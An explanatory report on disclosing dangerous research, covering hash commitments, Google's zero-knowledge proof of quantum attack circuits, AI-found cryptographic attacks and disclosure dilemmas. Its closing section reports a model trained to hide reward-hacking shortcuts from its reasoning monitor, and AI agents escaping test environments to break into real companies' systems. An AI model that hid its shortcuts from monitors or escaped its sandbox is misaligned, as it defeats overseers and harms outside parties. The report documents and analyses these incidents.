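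Labs that care even slightly about safety could agree to share findings that make models safer but not more capable, because sharing them wouldn't change any lab's speed in the race. Sharing them privately would avoid bad publicity and most of the work of writing a paper. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already arranged an agreement between leading labs to share some safety information. The full text isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much the labs must share or what happens if one of them doesn't.

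An agreement to share only safety research would be hardest to keep for work on human feedback and oversight, because sharing those methods can help a rival catch up. A lab could avoid sharing a valuable method by calling it capability research. Its partners would have trouble objecting, since the method would probably count as both safety and capability research.

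## Google's quantum circuits, 2026: proving a result without publishing it

A researcher who keeps a finding secret may still want to prove she has it, either to claim priority or to warn people of a danger. Google's quantum computing group did this at the end of March 2026. It had found a way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin using far fewer computing resources than earlier methods needed, and it published a mathematical proof that it had the method without revealing it. About two months later, a researcher in France published an equally good method.

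### Anagrams and sealed notes

In the summer of 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope what seemed to be a smaller body on either side of Saturn. He sent other astronomers, including Johannes Kepler, a string of 37 letters: *smaismrmilmepoetaleumibunenugttauiras*. That November he rearranged them into *altissimum planetam tergeminum observavi*, "I have observed the highest planet to be triple". If someone else had announced the discovery in the meantime, Galileo could have used the letters to show that he already knew. Robert Hooke announced his law of springs in the same way in 1676 and explained the anagram two years later.

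An anagram commits its author only loosely to a particular claim. Kepler rearranged Galileo's letters into bad Latin about two moons of Mars, so Galileo could have used the same letters to claim a different discovery. An anagram also shows only what its author claimed, not that the claim is true. Galileo's claim was wrong because his telescope was too weak to show clearly that he was looking at Saturn's rings.

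A sealed note deposited with an academy can contain the whole argument. In November 1772 the chemist Antoine Lavoisier left one with the French Academy of Sciences, recording that sulphur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn, and the Academy opened it the following May. The *Physical Review* later did much the same when it held back physicists' wartime papers at Gregory Breit's request. But nobody can use a note while it is sealed. The mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin sent the Academy a notebook on random processes in February 1940, while serving in the French army, and died that June. The Academy opened it only in 2000, long after others had worked out much of the same theory.

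### Hash commitments

A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file, which works as the file's fingerprint. Publishing the hash commits the author to the file without revealing it.

A simplified version uses only multiplication. Suppose a programmer finds a flaw on line 412 of a program. She puts a random number, 7359, after the line number to get 4127359, squares that to get 17,035,092,314,881, and publishes the middle six digits, 509231. After the program's owner fixes the flaw, she reveals 412 and 7359, and anyone can repeat the calculation to get 509231. Without the random number, a rival could try every line number until one produced 509231.

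The programmer could cheat with this toy, because several seven-digit numbers give the same six digits, so she could later reveal a different one. Real hash functions, such as SHA-256, make it practically impossible to find two files with the same hash or to work back from a hash to the file.

Anthropic used hashes in April 2026 for software flaws that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that they couldn't describe more than 99% of the flaws because these were still unpatched. Instead, they published 15 hashes of reports and working attacks for targets including web browsers, a phone's lock screen and cryptography software. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. They acknowledged in a footnote that a hash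 proves nothing about what is in a file, which could even be empty. Readers had to trust Anthropic's descriptions until the documents came out.

By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had listed 7,349 hashes in a public ledger. Each entry starts with only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity once it has told the maintainers, and names the software when the disclosure period ends. The date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared in the ledger. A hash is therefore strong evidence in a priority dispute only from the day outsiders could first see it.

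### Google's smaller circuits

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin and Ethereum wallets and much web traffic. It uses a rule for adding two points on a curve to get a third. The owner of a wallet chooses a secret number *k*, adds a fixed point to itself *k* times, and can safely publish the result. Shortcuts make this calculation quick, but recovering *k* from the result would take an ordinary computer about 2¹²⁸ steps by the best known methods. A large enough quantum computer could recover *k* in far fewer steps with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994.

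To estimate how large a quantum computer would have to be to break a key, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, designed two quantum circuits, or sequences of operations. They measured each circuit by its logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory, and its Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long the computer runs. One circuit needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates to break a key, and the other needs at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The fastest earlier design needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits. Another earlier design needed only 1,100 qubits but more than 100 billion gates.

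Each logical qubit consists of hundreds of physical ones, and the team estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run either circuit. That is about a twentieth of the previous estimate, but still far more than the hundreds in today's machines. The attack would take 18 to 23 minutes, but the machine could do half the work in advance. It could then find a private key about 9 minutes after the owner revealed the matching public key by making a payment. Bitcoin takes 10 minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief would sometimes have time to redirect the money.

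### Why Google withheld them

Google's team had previously published circuits of this kind in full. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Craig Gidney (2026) says he found the main improvement about a year before that post and meant to publish it as usual, but met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing". He thought it possible, though unlikely, that quantum computers would be able to break real keys within a few years. If so, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time, and a published circuit might help attackers more than defenders.

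Defenders still needed to know how few resources an attack now required. Babbush and colleagues also worried that a frightening but unsupported estimate could damage public confidence in a cryptocurrency, which is part of what gives it value. The zero-knowledge proof was a compromise between publishing the circuits and publishing nothing. Gidney admits he was easy to persuade because he thought such proofs were fun and had always wanted to publish one. In Google's announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said they had engaged with the US government, and they urged other research teams to do as Google had done.

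The team compared its approach to responsible disclosure, also called coordinated disclosure, which allows time for a repair. The comparison is imperfect because elliptic-curve cryptography can't be patched. Everyone who uses it has to switch to a different system, which Google aims to do by 2029.

### What the proof checked

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without showing why. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. He hides them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. She then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. So 20 correct answers are enough to convince him that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball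 is which colour.

Google's claim was that it had a circuit of a certain size that adds points on Bitcoin's curve. Point addition is the main cost of the attack, and an ordinary computer can simulate the kind of circuit that Google used for it. The team wrote a checking program and ran it on the secret circuit. The program did four things:

1. It calculated the circuit's SHA-256 hash and made the hash public.
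2. It used the circuit itself as the starting point for generating 9,024 random-looking test inputs, so that the team couldn't simply pick easy ones.
3. It ran the circuit on every input and checked that it added the points correctly.
4. It checked that the circuit stayed within the stated limits. For the version with fewer qubits, these were 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates.

A second piece of software turned the record of this run into a short proof. Anyone can use the proof to confirm that the program ran as described and that the circuit passed, without seeing the circuit.

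If a circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰. The chance has to be that small because an author can make a harmless change to a circuit, get a new set of tests, and try again. A circuit that fails on one input in a thousand would pass about once in every 8,300 attempts, and an author could easily make that many. The proof therefore shows only that the circuit is right on at least 99% of inputs. This is good enough for the attack, since a 1% error rate would make Shor's algorithm fail at most 1% of the time.

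The rest is arithmetic. The whole attack takes 28 point additions, each of which also needs 3 × 2¹⁶ gates to look up values in a table:

$$28 \times (2{,}700{,}000 + 3 \times 2^{16}) \approx 81 \text{ million},$$

which is within the announced 90 million. The proof doesn't cover this step. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, by a security consultancy, points out that an error elsewhere in the algorithm would have gone unnoticed, although the methods used there are well established. It also objects that outsiders could confirm a claim Google had chosen but couldn't examine or improve the design. The consultancy still advised its clients to build new systems without elliptic curves, because switching too late would cost far more than switching too early.

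### A forged proof

About two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that exploited bugs in Google's checking program. It passed Google's own verification as proof of a better circuit, with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that its researcher Keegan Ryan had found the bugs and that the company had made no advance in quantum computing.

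Each instruction in a circuit has a code number for its type, and the program didn't check that the number was valid. Ryan found invalid numbers that made the program carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. The forged circuit really used almost six million Toffoli gates.

The program also let an instruction use the same qubit as both input and output, which made it possible to reset a qubit to zero. Ordinary gates in a real quantum circuit can't do this because they have to be reversible. With resets, Ryan could build the point addition from ordinary, irreversible logic, but he still had to work hard on the arithmetic to use fewer qubits than Google.

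Google fixed the bugs, and Trail of Bits accepted that Google's scientific claims were unaffected. Before the fix, though, a valid proof couldn't distinguish a real circuit from a fake one, so people who believed Google were relying on its reputation. Ryan concluded that such proofs still require trust, but in software rather than scientific experts. He had found the bugs only because Google had published the checking program and clear instructions for using it.

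### The circuits in public

On 1 June, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria released two circuits about the same size as Google's, with all the code, in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). His circuits used about 1.5% more qubits but fewer gates. He was well placed to do this because he had already helped to design the circuit with the fewest qubits, according to Ivezic (2026) in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*.

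The hardest part of adding two points is a division. Schrottenloher's circuit first runs Euclid's algorithm, a method for finding common divisors, and records each step in compressed form. It then replays the record to get the answer, which takes less memory than doing both at once. He took the idea from an earlier paper by Google researchers, who had used it in a different quantum algorithm.

Gidney had expected this. His team had published that paper four months before the proof, and he writes that anyone could have uncovered the secret by reading the team's earlier work and putting "two and two together". Quantum circuits share the same basic parts, so a better way to multiply in one algorithm is likely to improve others. To keep the elliptic-curve circuits secret for long, Google would also have had to withhold results that had nothing to do with breaking codes. Any team that withholds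 partial results faces this difficulty, since its other papers may already contain most of what a rival needs.

An open contest soon produced smaller circuits. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than a hundred people, most of them working with AI agents, improved one another's point-addition circuits from 30 May. Entrants competed for the lowest product of qubits and gates, and by 26 July the best score was less than half of Google's. The contest's task was easier, because one of the two points was fixed in advance, but a version adapted to the real attack still used fewer qubits and gates than Google's low-qubit circuit. In September the contestants described another circuit in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), and detected no failures on 100,000 inputs.

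| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Trail of Bits (forged) | 1,164 | 0 reported |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Long and colleagues, adapted from July's best | 1,162 | 1.7 million |
| Long and colleagues, September | 1,419 | 1.4 million |

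The contest figures aren't strictly comparable with the others, because the teams count resources and test for errors differently. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both Google's paper and the *ECDSA.Fail* paper.

### Anagram, hash and proof compared

| | Anagram | Hash | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows at once | The author claims to know something | The author has some file | The author has a result that passes a stated test |
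| What it shows later | What the claim was, if the letters have only one sensible reading | Exactly which file the author had | Which result passed, if the proof also includes a hash |
| What it leaks | The letters, which may suggest the subject | Almost nothing beyond what the author chooses to add | That the result exists, how good it is and often something about the method |
| Whether others can build on it | No | No | They can plan around the figures but can't improve the method |

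A hash is enough for someone who only wants to establish a date and will publish soon. Google needed more than a hash because it wanted people to start replacing their cryptography while the circuits were still secret.

A more informative announcement also gives more away. Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that their proof revealed two features of their method, but said that both were common in earlier work. The number of qubits was also a clue. Ryan knew that one standard way of doing the division needs about 512 extra qubits to keep it reversible, and saw that Google's total left no room for them. If the hidden circuit used that method, it had to somehow do without them, so a specialist could tell what problem to work on.

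Google's proof secured some priority. Schrottenloher presents his circuits as matching an existing result, and Gidney congratulated him on being the first to match it. But later researchers can give detailed credit only for what they can read. Long and colleagues use Google's hidden circuits as a benchmark to beat. They credit the method to an earlier open paper by the Google researchers, and they credit Schrottenloher with applying it to elliptic curves, although Gidney's team had apparently done so first.

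### Does an announcement speed up rediscovery?

Whether an announcement speeds up rediscovery matters to anyone who announces a dangerous result without the details, as AI companies did later in 2026 with weaknesses in encryption. Gidney believes that it does, for two reasons. Refusing to share a solution attracts attention, and in a field as small as quantum computing that could increase the number of people working on a problem a hundredfold. People also work better when they know a solution exists. He gives the example of George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics as a student because he thought they were homework.

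In April, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had predicted in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that other groups might soon find the circuit once they knew it was possible. One of his readers mentioned a 2017 attack on ordinary encryption, which someone had reconstructed within a week of an announcement that left out the details.

The timing of Schrottenloher's paper is weaker evidence than it looks that Google's proof influenced the rediscovery. The key idea became public four months before the proof, and he published two months after it. Even if the proof had no effect and the rediscovery was equally likely at any point in those six months, there was a one-in-three chance that it would fall in the last two. Other people were working on the problem anyway. Days after Google's announcement, a Chinese team released a different design that saved qubits, too soon to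 have been a response.

The contest is better evidence that the announcement drew people in, since Gidney says it was a direct consequence of Google's paper. But Long and colleagues found no sign that the contestants or their AI agents had thought of using the record-and-replay method on elliptic curves before Schrottenloher published it. They adopted it quickly once he had. This suggests that the published method helped them far more than knowing what Google had achieved, but the contest was only days old and had few participants, so it doesn't show that the announcement was useless as a hint.

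The announcement probably brought the rediscovery forward, though perhaps by less than the earlier paper did. Gidney now thinks such proofs have negligible benefits and many drawbacks, and that "we should just publish openly". One drawback he lists is personal danger. If quantum computers could already break keys, criminals would know from a proof exactly whom to threaten for the method.

Cryptographers had given Aaronson the same advice. He had compared the situation to that of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who calculated in 1940 how much uranium a bomb would need and didn't publish the answer. The experts he most respected rejected the comparison. They told him that their field had decades of experience and that the right course was to publish, even if that frightened people who still used vulnerable systems, because perhaps those people needed to be frightened.

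A two-month delay can be very useful when maintainers can patch a flaw in that time, as with some of the bugs in Anthropic's ledger. In Google's case, it did little for users of elliptic curves, because no existing machine could have run the circuits and replacing the cryptography will take years. Secrecy would have protected them only if it lasted until such machines existed or everyone had switched.

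## AI-found attacks on encryption, July to December 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic published full papers and code for two attacks on cryptography that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. In December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in cryptography, but they did not name the algorithms. People use the cryptography in the December announcement every day, whereas nobody yet relied on the systems that the July attacks weakened.

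### HAWK and the missing symmetry

HAWK is a method for making digital signatures, which let a browser check that it is connected to the real website. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and NIST, the American standards agency, was considering it as a standard. In May 2026 NIST sent nine schemes to a third round of review, which it expected to last about two years (*Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*, 2026). HAWK was the only one of the nine based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

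HAWK creates a key by disguising a very simple lattice. The secret key is a matrix *B* that produces the disguise, and the public key is *Q* = *B*\**B*, where *B*\* is a transposed copy of *B*. To forge signatures, an attacker has to recover *B*, or an equivalent matrix, from *Q*.

In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) took the first step towards doing this faster. They showed that anyone who knew an unusual symmetry of the lattice could recover the key by solving a problem of at most half the size. They knew of no such symmetry, so HAWK was still safe. Pulles was one of HAWK's designers, and attacking one's own scheme is normal in cryptography. Van Gent now thinks that only one modest step was missing, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

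Claude found that step, which Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe in full. The entries of *B* are built from powers of a number ζ. Changing ζ to −ζ throughout turns *B* into a second matrix, τ(*B*), and the attack looks for

$$V = B^{-1}\tau(B),$$

which supplies the missing symmetry. It works in three stages:

1. The attacker doesn't know *B*, but *V* satisfies equations whose coefficients come from the public key alone. The solutions form a new lattice, and *V* is one of its shortest vectors.
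2. The attacker searches for the shortest vectors. For the version called HAWK-512, this means solving problems in 257 dimensions, where the designers had expected 452.
3. Van Gent and Pulles's method turns *V* into a working key.

| Gates needed to recover a key | Earlier estimate | Proved by Straznickas and Weis | Their estimate for practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | about 2⁸¹ |
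| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | about 2¹⁴⁷ |

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. The proven reduction is somewhat smaller, but the practical estimate is close to half. Both full-size versions of HAWK are still impractical to break. The researchers did recover keys for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a target, in a few hours on one server.

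The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 worth of computing. The person in charge was not an expert on lattices and mostly helped Claude organise the project. One copy of the model rejected the key idea before a second copy found a way to use it.

### From June to the withdrawal

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, at least four weeks before it told the public. It also consulted academics and gave advance copies to the US government and to companies. It didn't say when officials received theirs, so they may have learned of the attack before the designers did.

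On 28 July Anthropic published the attack on its website and announced it on NIST's public forum. The next day HAWK's designers confirmed that the attack worked and withdrew the scheme. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reports that doubling HAWK's parameters would have repaired it but made it too inefficient to compete.

Other researchers were close behind Anthropic. In June, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) had described a far more powerful attack in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, but then reported a mistake in it. On 30 July, two days after Anthropic's release, Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026) submitted *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* to the Cryptology ePrint Archive. Their method also reduces the size of the problem. It needs 385 dimensions for HAWK-512, which is a real improvement on the designers' figure but much weaker than Claude's result. They had probably started before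 they saw Anthropic's paper. If Anthropic had given the designers until the autumn before publishing, it would probably have lost its claim to the first serious attack, though not to the best one.

The archive, where cryptographers usually post their work, received Anthropic's paper only on 3 August, so by its dates alone Mureau and Pellet-Mary would come first. Anthropic's claim to be first depends on its website and the forum announcement, which are public and dated, leaving little room for dispute.

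The technical paper has a section on van Gent and Pulles's earlier step, but Anthropic calls it only "prior work" in its announcement. Straznickas and Weis thank the HAWK team for advice on attribution, which they describe as "something AI-assisted work makes more difficult". A model trained on the literature can combine several people's ideas without its operator knowing whose they are.

Léo Ducas, another of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University that the last step is often easier than finding the right direction, because by then you know where you want to go. If he is right, proportional credit would give van Gent and Pulles the larger share. AI makes the problem worse for anyone who publishes a first step, because a company with no expertise in the subject can now buy the second for $100,000.

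### A shortened AES and the unfinished results

AES, the second July target, is the most widely used cipher for keeping data private. AES-128 scrambles a message in ten rounds, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to measure its safety margin. Claude sped up the best earlier attack on seven rounds by a factor of 200 to 800, mainly by removing a stage in which the attacker had to try 256 possible values.

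The attack is still useless in practice. It needs the encryptions of about 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, all under the same key. Nobody has run the full attack, so Anthropic calculated its speed from tests of its parts and tried the whole method only on a much smaller cipher. Claude took about a week to find the improvement, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because it produces a key that researchers can test by trying to sign messages with it.

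Anthropic mentioned several other results without describing how they worked. The most striking was an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. Claude's attack needed fewer than 2³⁰ pairs of messages and ran in under an hour on a desktop computer, while the best published attack needed 2⁹⁸ pairs. Claude also broke 6 of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent and made small improvements to attacks on Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1.

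These are partial results, since Anthropic said it was still working on them and hoped to publish the details. By naming them, the company claimed priority and kept its lead, but it also showed competitors which ciphers were worth attacking. That did no obvious harm to users, because none of the attacks on the ciphers reached the full number of rounds.

Anthropic ended the July post by asking what researchers should do if a model broke a system that people depended on. It couldn't yet answer this, and thought the answer would need input from academia, government and industry.

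### A false alarm in November

The next disclosure showed how hard it is to prepare an announcement quietly. In November, Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers new findings on lattice problems, which underlie some of the standards meant to replace today's encryption. Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When* that *Nature* published a story on 26 November speculating about a devastating breakthrough. A cryptic tweet then pointed people to the website of a new Cryptography Incident Review Group, which listed well-known cryptographers and promised a statement.

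When Anthropic released the findings, the group concluded that the new attack would take more computation than attacks already known against the standards, so nothing in use had become less safe. The group was set up to give calm advice, but Knodel notes that people took its appearance as evidence of a catastrophe. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had drawn a similar inference from silence, and his was correct.

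### The December announcement

The American government was the first to speak about the more serious discovery. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and intercepts foreign ones, announced that leading AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. According to Associated Press' *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026), the NSA and two other government bodies also said that recent advances didn't yet pose an immediate and widespread threat. Eight technology companies backed the government's call to switch to post-quantum cryptography, the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, one of the eight, confirmed that "we were briefed on something" and said he couldn't give all the details.

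The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave a little more detail. According to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, he said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

OpenAI and Anthropic published their joint statement on 5 December. In the version on OpenAI's website, they wrote that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the November lattice papers, and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them "promptly" to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

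They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines". They also said they were tightening security around their strongest models and adding safeguards to stop those models from helping to develop new attacks. They would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of in several years.

### Who was first?

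Outsiders can't tell which company was ahead, or even whether there was a race. The companies said they had worked separately, but didn't say whether they had found the same weaknesses. The statement contains no hash or zero-knowledge proof that either could later use to support a claim. The government presumably knows when it received each report. If it releases its records, they could settle which company was ahead, as the *Physical Review*'s dates did for plutonium.

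Neither company has a claim under the priority rule yet. A third group that worked out one of the attacks and published it would be first in the literature.

The companies didn't explain why they were withholding the dates. Leaving them out removes one reason for rivals to reveal too much. If either company had claimed to be first, the other might have released details to show that it had gone further or started sooner. Joliot refused to delay publication in 1939 partly because he didn't trust competing laboratories to delay theirs, and a joint announcement deals with that problem for the two companies that signed it. But without dates, outsiders can't check that the companies told the government promptly or work out how quickly their models found the weaknesses.

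They probably lost little by giving up academic credit. A university cryptographer needs to publish a method to show what she can do, but an AI company gets much of the benefit of a result once people know that its unreleased model can find such attacks, and the announcement was enough for that.

### Why coordinated disclosure fits badly

Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise between publishing a flaw and hiding it. Someone who finds a bug in a program first tells the program's maker privately, and they agree on a publication date, typically a few months away. The maker writes a fix, users install it, and the finder then publishes the details and gets the credit. They set the date in advance because a maker with no deadline might never fix the flaw.

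HAWK suited this procedure well, even though its flaw was mathematical. Its designers were a single group who could act on the warning, and they had time to check it. Nobody was using the scheme, so withdrawing it left no users exposed.

No single party can repair an algorithm that is already in use. NIST can change a standard, but it can't change the browsers, bank machines and railway systems that follow it, and both ends of a connection have to support the new algorithm before they can use it. Whitehouse compared the job to preparing computers for the year 2000. LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'* reports that he asked people to imagine having to touch every piece of software that communicates over the internet.

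About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, but the rest will take much longer. Britain wants its most important services to switch by 2031 and everything else by 2035. An American executive order gives critical federal systems until the end of 2030, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. If OpenAI and Anthropic published after the 135 days that Anthropic set for software bugs, most of these systems would still be exposed. Waiting for everyone to switch would work only if they kept the secret for years and nobody else found the same weakness in the meantime.

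Even a complete switch to new cryptography protects only the messages people send after they adopt it. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later.

The companies and governments instead publicised the remedy and told almost nobody what the flaw was. They could do this because a replacement already existed, and organisations had to adopt it anyway to prepare for quantum computers. If the post-quantum standards themselves had had a serious weakness, as people feared in November, officials would have had much less to recommend. The approach also makes planning difficult. An organisation that uses several old algorithms can't tell which to replace first, and its managers have to find the money based on a warning they can't examine.

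The joint statement also gives no date or condition for publishing the methods, so the public can't tell whether the companies will eventually disclose them as part of an orderly repair or keep them secret.

### The request for a pause

*The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. The agency didn't immediately respond to AFP's inquiry. The request appears more limited in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, Head Topics' summary of a German report. In that account, the companies could continue, but only through small teams that coordinated closely with the agency. The request followed a discovery other than the one about lattices.

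There is a reasonable case for such a limit. Models can now find weaknesses in days, but replacing the affected cryptography takes years, so each discovery adds another secret that somebody could leak or steal. Giving fewer people access reduces the chance of a leak or theft.

In an essay that week, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research. She wanted researchers to disclose their findings carefully, but thought nobody could assume that such discoveries would stay inside one country or a few laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her in their statement and added that American labs are not the only ones doing research. AFP reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) that the statement appeared to confirm that the companies' tests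 were continuing.

Goldwasser's argument is stronger for some research than for the rest. The attack on HAWK stopped a weak scheme from becoming a standard, and only continued attacks can show whether the post-quantum standards deserve the trust governments are now asking people to place in them. A pause covering that work would leave everyone less safe. Looking for more weaknesses in algorithms that organisations already plan to replace is less useful, though it may show which to replace first.

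How much time a pause would gain depends on how far behind the other laboratories are. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third could do so soon, but both had unusually strong models, and the joint statement of December gives no dates for judging the gap. The NSA would also be an awkward sole partner because it intercepts foreign communications and may see some value in a weakness that stays secret. In November, independent cryptographers could examine the evidence and tell the public that the danger was small, but the December statement mentions consultation only with the government.

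## Unfinished safety findings at Google and OpenAI, October 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic consulted the US government before announcing the weaknesses they had found in encryption, but for most safety findings, a company alone decides what to tell outsiders and when. In October 2026, Google published the results of a mistake it had made while training a model. The same month, OpenAI defended firing three safety researchers, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information.

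### Google's training accident

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour, often with the help of another model. One common kind is taking a shortcut, or getting a good score without doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to write a program might write one that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. A monitor can easily catch this if the model has written down its plan.

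*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. The shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model had mostly become harder to catch, although anyone who judged it by its reasoning would have thought it had improved a great deal.

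Google gave the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The danger was already well known. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's review of the model's safety documents, calls it "obvious" that training directly on the reasoning risks making it useless for monitoring. Google therefore had little priority to claim, but it did have figures from a training run that had gone wrong, which a company would be reluctant to arrange on purpose.

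Google also had an interest in other companies learning from the mistake. A developer that never penalises a model's reasoning gives up a quick way to make the model look better behaved, which may put it at a disadvantage if its rivals are less careful. In the safety report issued with Gemini 4 Argon, Google urged the rest of the industry to keep models' reasoning transparent, and the accident supports that appeal. Admitting a mistake may also have made Google's favourable findings more believable, such as the finding that Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to encourage it to.

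Rivals learned to check whether any penalty in their own training affects the model's reasoning, and not to trust a drop in openly discussed shortcuts. Neither lesson explains how to build a stronger model, so this would be an easy finding to share widely under Hobbhahn and Chan's differential publishing.

The percentages don't show how many shortcuts the model took or how serious they were, and a single run can't show how large the effect would be in another model. Google was also guarded about its safety methods in general. Its safety report is 217 pages long, but thezvi found the description of its safeguards vague, which he attributed to trade secrets, and he couldn't tell what many of the scores meant.

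Google made a different decision that May, after a Gemini model reached the internet during security tests and got into the systems of three real companies. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google notified the companies but didn't think the incidents warranted public disclosure, because they had caused no harm. It later confirmed them to *The Wall Street Journal*. The testing firm whose faulty set-up had let the model reach the internet also worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Google helped the firm change its procedures, which may have protected those customers, but they could also have acted on a warning themselves.

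### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let researchers from two non-profit organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August. About five weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, who had been its main technical contact with METR.

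OpenAI at first said only that three people had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". *The Wall Street Journal*, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cited unnamed sources in reporting that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. On 9 October OpenAI published a longer statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. It said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it generally kept employment matters private.

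The researchers had given their side the day before. In a post reprinted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he was told in person he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said nobody told him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

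Balesni similarly wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. The three said in their joint letter, quoted in the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

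Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three also used the letter to deny being the source of a news story about new OpenAI model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and that Wang had once opened a sensitive email by accident and told an executive about it.

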